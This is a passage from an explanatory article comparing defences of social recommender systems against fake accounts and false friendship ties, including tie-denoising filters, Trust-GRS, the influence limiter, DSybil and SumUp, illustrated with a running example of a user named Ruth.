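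Choi and colleagues tested PULSE, their 2026 model, by replacing 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the ties in the Douban-Book and Yelp data with random ones. PULSE remained more accurate than GBSR and two other social models at every level. The researchers suggest this is because a few random ties hardly change which community a user belongs to, and because PULSE gives little weight to friends who behave differently from the user.

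They also ran a test meant to be harder, in which they changed the ties to break up the network's communities. The table shows NDCG@20 before and after the changes.

| Model | Douban-Book | Yelp | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHCN | 0.1165 → 0.1159 | 0.0615 → 0.0617 | 0.0373 → 0.0381 |
| DSL | 0.0987 → 0.0993 | 0.0534 → 0.0537 | 0.0343 → 0.0339 |
| GBSR | 0.1167 → 0.1170 | 0.0618 → 0.0622 | 0.0388 → 0.0391 |
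| PULSE | 0.1330 → 0.1335 | 0.0706 → 0.0710 | 0.0421 → 0.0410 |

The attack had almost no effect. Nine of the twelve scores rose slightly, and the largest fall was 2.6 per cent. Choi and colleagues take PULSE's lead in this test as evidence of robustness, but PULSE had a similar lead before the attack. MHCN, which has no component for removing bad ties, held up as well as GBSR, which has one. Since the attack didn't harm the unprotected model, this test can't show whether a filter gives any protection.

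Random ties in these tests also differ from an attacker's ties because they lead to genuine users, who have their own tastes and are not promoting a film. The errors from random ties partly cancel out, and the ties tend to join people with little in common, which is the pattern a similarity filter is designed to detect.

An attacker chooses both whom a fake user befriends and what it rates, so a filter based on shared taste will catch some fake ties more easily than others. MultiAttack did the most damage in its pilot tests when fake users befriended people from different communities and chose obscure items, and the filter should catch many of those ties. The stranger who copies Ruth's two ratings is much harder to detect. In the earlier cosine example, the stranger's similarity to Ruth was 0.79, while Omar's was only 0.28 because of his long record. A filter that cut Ruth's least similar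 friend on that measure would remove Omar and keep the fake.

GDMSR and GBSR learn more complicated measures than the cosine and might do better. But they still rely on the choices people have made, and in this case the attacker supplied half of that evidence. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* shows that the same weakness exists without ties, since recommenders based on each user's most similar users are highly susceptible to manipulation.

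Influence can make the problem worse. *Dual-domain Collaborative Denoising for Social Recommendation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who likes electronics but clicks on a dress because a friend shared it. The click makes his record more like his friend's, so a filter based on preferences keeps a tie it should have treated as doubtful. Ruth would create the same problem if she watched the horror film because the stranger liked it.

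Chen and colleagues' model cleans both kinds of data in turn. It uses people's choices to filter ties, then uses the remaining ties to check whether each choice fits the person's social circle, and repeats the process. It should catch the dress if the man's other friends all prefer electronics. In Ruth's case, the stranger is part of the circle the model uses, so the horror film would look more plausible than it should.

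Researchers could easily test how well these filters resist a real attack. They could run the published attack on FilmTrust with and without each filter, let the attacker copy the target's ratings, and count how often the promoted film still reaches the target's list. No one appears to have done this for GDMSR, GBSR, SGIL or PULSE. MultiAttack has been tested against adversarial training and an anomaly detector, but neither filters ties.

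### Records that are too easy to learn

A service could instead look for the false ratings that make a false tie useful. *Trust-GRS* (2025), by Mu, Liu and colleagues, suggests that training loss could help identify fake users. In its pilot study, the loss fell faster for fake users than for real ones under all nine attacks, which means the model learned to predict the fakes' choices sooner. Mu and colleagues suspect this is because there are few fakes and they resemble each other.

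Deleting the users whom the model learns fastest is too crude a defence. In one test, after five rounds of training, the 0.5 per cent of records with the lowest loss were all fake, but about a fifth of the lowest 5 per cent were genuine. Even larger deletions left enough fakes to keep the promoted items appearing, and they cut the recommender's accuracy by up to 41 per cent.

Trust-GRS treats the 0.5 per cent of users that the model learns fastest as initial suspects. It looks for items that many of them share, because accounts working for the same seller have to promote the same product. It scores those items with a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links. Each user's suspicion score is the average score of the items they have used, so the method can also find fakes outside the initial 0.5 per cent. The final recommender then gives less weight to suspicious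 users and items.

Mu and colleagues tested Trust-GRS against 12 attacks on three datasets, with fake profiles making up 5 per cent of the data. Without it, the promoted items' hit rates in users' top 50 were 0.04 to 1.3 per cent on LightGCN and reached 9.5 per cent on recommenders trained with newer methods. Trust-GRS reduced the rate to zero every time. However, it relies on a threshold to decide when an item counts as fake. Stronger attacks needed a lower threshold, and lowering it too far reduced the recommender's accuracy by up to 31 per cent.

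New users could be more likely than others to be wrongly suspected. Suppose Trust-GRS correctly flags the horror film, giving it a score of 1, and Ruth has watched it as well as her two thrillers. Her suspicion score is 1/3. Someone who had watched it and 19 other films would score 1/20, and a newcomer who had watched only the horror film would score 1, the same as a fake account that had rated nothing else.

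Trust-GRS doesn't use social ties. It might still weaken an attack made through them, because the stranger's top rating would count for little once the service had flagged the film. But it needs many fake accounts to identify the film they are promoting, and the FilmTrust attacker used one account among 1,642 users. The lowest 0.5 per cent would be eight people, and even if the fake account were one of them, there would be no second one to help identify the film.

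*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of research as a cat-and-mouse game, in which each new defence counters existing attacks and prompts new attacks. It proposes instead a recommender with a proven limit on the damage an attack can do. Several systems based on this idea had appeared more than a decade earlier.

### Influence that an account has to earn

Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, don't try to decide who is fake. Their algorithm, the influence limiter, tracks how much each account's past ratings have improved or worsened the predictions for a particular user. It then restricts how far the account can move that user's next prediction. The most damage account $j$ can do on the next item is

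$$\frac{c}{n}+\sum_{\text{past items}}\big(\text{error before } j\text{'s rating}-\text{error after it}\big).$$

Each account starts with an allowance of $c/n$, where $c$ is the total damage that the system's operator will tolerate and $n$ is the number of fake accounts that the system should withstand. The allowance grows when the account improves predictions and shrinks when it makes them worse.

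Suppose Ruth's service allows 100 fake accounts to add at most 10 stars of error in total, so each account starts with 0.1 stars. For simplicity, error here is the gap between the predicted rating and the one Ruth later gives, so moving a prediction by 0.1 stars can make it worse by at most 0.1. The stranger rates three good films honestly before Ruth has seen them and then promotes the horror film.

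| Film | Allowance before | Prediction without and with the stranger | Ruth's rating | Allowance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good film | 0.1 | 3.0 → 3.1 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Second good film | 0.2 | 3.0 → 3.2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Third good film | 0.4 | 3.0 → 3.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Horror film | 0.8 | 3.0 → 3.8 | 1 | 0 |

The honest ratings reduced the error by 0.7 stars in total and the dishonest one added 0.8, so the net damage was 0.1 stars, the amount the service had allowed. A hundred such accounts would do 10 stars of damage.

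Copying Ruth's old ratings defeats a similarity filter but gains the stranger no influence here, because once she has rated a film, there is no prediction left to improve. The stranger has to supply useful information first, and each deception uses up the influence gained that way. Resnick and Sami show that the best way to gain influence is to rate honestly, so the limits don't tempt genuine users to distort their ratings.

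However, the guarantee covers accuracy over all items, but a seller cares about one. In the example, the stranger gave three honest ratings and could then push the horror film up by 0.8 stars, which might be worth the effort.

Resnick and Sami acknowledge that the limiter also measures damage incompletely. It counts only the immediate change in a prediction and ignores how later ratings would have changed it. A fake account could praise an obvious hit a day before Omar does and collect credit for a correction he would have made anyway. It could then use that credit on the horror film. The limiter would record little or no net damage, although Ruth would have been better off without the account. Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger in recommenders than in financial markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can predict how a rating will affect later predictions.

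### What protection costs honest newcomers

Omar would start with the same 0.1 stars as the stranger. In the example, the allowance at most doubles with each rating, so he would need at least four accurate ratings before he could move a prediction by a full star. If the service wanted to withstand a million fakes while tolerating the same total damage, he would start with 0.00001 stars and need at least 17 accurate ratings.

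Resnick and Sami prove that the information their algorithm loses from each genuine account is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$, and that every algorithm with the same guarantee must lose about that much in the worst case. Information is lost because an account that guesses at random will sometimes look well informed by luck. It takes many ratings to tell such an account from an informed one, and until then a safe system has to restrict both. No useful recommender can offer this guarantee against an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore everyone.

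The drawback is more immediate for Ruth. An account gains influence over her predictions only when she rates something it has already rated, and she has rated two films. Even Omar's allowance could be at most 0.4 stars with 100 possible fakes, and would be practically zero with a million. The limiter would keep the stranger from doing much harm, but it would also block her real friends' help when she needs it most. A service could instead let accounts gain influence from groups of similar users. The limiter already allows this for people who receive identical recommendations, but Resnick and Sami leave how to pool evidence from different users safely to future work.

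### Enough help from trusted voters

*DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, aims to cope with millions or billions of fake accounts on services such as the news site Digg, where people vote for stories they like. It keeps a separate record for each user of which voters have been helpful, and gives less weight to a voter who has backed something the user found bad.

DSybil sets an unusually strict condition for increasing trust. If the user is already getting "enough help" from trusted voters, nobody gains trust, even by voting for something good. Without this rule, fake accounts could build up trust by backing stories that the user would have found anyway, and exploit it later. The rule also prevents honest latecomers from gaining trust. If three prolific film fans already serve Ruth well, a fourth with equally good judgement gains no trust by agreeing with them.

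The guarantee limits the number of bad items that the user ends up consuming. Even against the best possible attack, it grows no faster than

$$D\log M,$$

where $M$ is the largest number of fakes that vote for any one item. $D$ is the smallest number of honest users who have between them voted for a large share of the good items, such as 60 per cent. $D$ tends to be small because a few enthusiasts cast a large proportion of the votes on most sites. The logarithm makes extra fakes remarkably ineffective. Going from a thousand fake votes per item to ten billion multiplies $\log M$ by only 3.3.

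Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg. With up to ten billion fake voters per story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12 per cent of the recommendations were bad. That share fell to 6 per cent for users who had started using DSybil a day before the attack, enough time to read perhaps twenty stories, and to 4 per cent for those who had started a month before. New users are therefore the least protected.

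This is consistent with Resnick and Sami's proof, because DSybil assumes more about how honest people vote and still needs some limit on $M$. Yu and colleagues suggest that once an item attracts an enormous number of votes, each voting account should have to solve a weekly puzzle that takes a computer one minute. A week has about 10,000 minutes, so an attacker would need a million computers working non-stop to keep ten billion accounts voting.

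DSybil would not be a natural fit for Ruth's service. It requires each item to be either good or bad for a given user, and Yu and colleagues say it does not yet suit services with five-star ratings. It also assumes that people want some good items and don't mind missing others, so an attack that buried a good film would not count as damage if Ruth found another film she liked.

### Limiting the votes that pass through ties

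SumUp, a third system from the same period, does rely on the social network. According to Yu and colleagues, it treats votes as a flow through friendships and uses the maximum flow to decide how many to count. In the simplest version, each tie can carry one vote. If the stranger creates 500 fake accounts behind a single tie to a real user, all 500 can vote for the horror film, but only one vote counts.

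If fake accounts have $g$ ties to real users, SumUp counts at most about $g$ fake votes. This guarantee requires an up-to-date map of the whole network, and it holds only when a small proportion of honest users vote on the item. SumUp also can't count an honest newcomer's vote until somebody connects with them, because votes travel along ties.

Yu and colleagues argue that even a limit of $g$ is too weak for recommendations, because so few people vote on any one item. In a network of a million users with ten ties each, if 1 per cent of users vote on a film, it gets 10,000 honest votes. An attacker who takes over 1,000 real accounts gains 10,000 ties, enough to match those votes. Creating fake accounts and befriending real users might be quicker. Fake accounts in Renren's largest connected group had about 155 real friends each, and at that rate 65 fakes would supply 10,000 ties.

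Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu, in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, criticise defences that infer trust from the network. These defences usually assume that ties to honest people are hard for an attacker to form, and then limit the damage per tie. Schoenebeck and colleagues say the defences miss a simple kind of attack that has already occurred on real sites.

The limit may not matter for an obscure film, because if none of Ruth's real friends has voted on it, the stranger's one vote is the only evidence.

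### Properties that can't all hold

Nobody designing a trust-based recommender can have everything they might reasonably want. Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, proved this for a simple setting in which some people vote for or against an item and the system gives everyone else a positive, negative or neutral recommendation. They proposed five axioms:

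- **Symmetry:** only people's positions in the network and their votes matter, and the system treats votes for and against alike.
- **Positive response:** if Ruth's recommendation is neutral and she starts to trust someone who voted for the film, it becomes positive.
- **Independence of irrelevant stuff:** people whom Ruth can't reach by following links of trust have no effect on her recommendation, and neither do links that lead away from someone who has voted.
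- **Neighbourhood consensus:** if everyone Lena trusts voted for the film, other people's recommendations are the same as if she had voted for it too.
- **Transitivity:** if Ruth trusts one group more than a second, and the second more than a third, she trusts the first more than the third.

No system can satisfy all five, although any four are possible together. A designer has to give one up or weaken it.

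The axioms are sensible when ties are genuine, but some of them help an attacker when ties are false. Positive response lets the stranger decide the recommendation whenever Ruth's real friends are evenly divided. Symmetry requires treating the stranger the same as a real friend with the same position and vote. But independence offers some protection, because fake accounts that Ruth can't reach through a chain of trust can't affect her recommendations.

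The influence limiter avoids part of this problem by judging accounts on their history, which the axioms leave out. But it then has to trade off resisting fake accounts against using what honest newcomers know. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible tastes. Horror fans and thriller fans could therefore use the same system without agreeing on whose judgement is good.

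### Use on real services

There seems to be no public record of a large service using any of these defences. GDMSR may have come closest, because one of its designers worked at WeChat and the team considered the needs of a platform with hundreds of millions of ties. Constantly retraining a filter at that scale would take too much computation, so they trained it on only 30 per cent of the interaction data and then applied it using all of the data. It still improved accuracy on most measures. The published tests of GDMSR, GBSR, SGIL, PULSE and Trust-GRS all used public datasets.

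Platforms also filter ties in other ways. Meta, for example, uses models to decide which friends are close enough for a friend bubble, and copying Ruth's film ratings would have little effect on the result.
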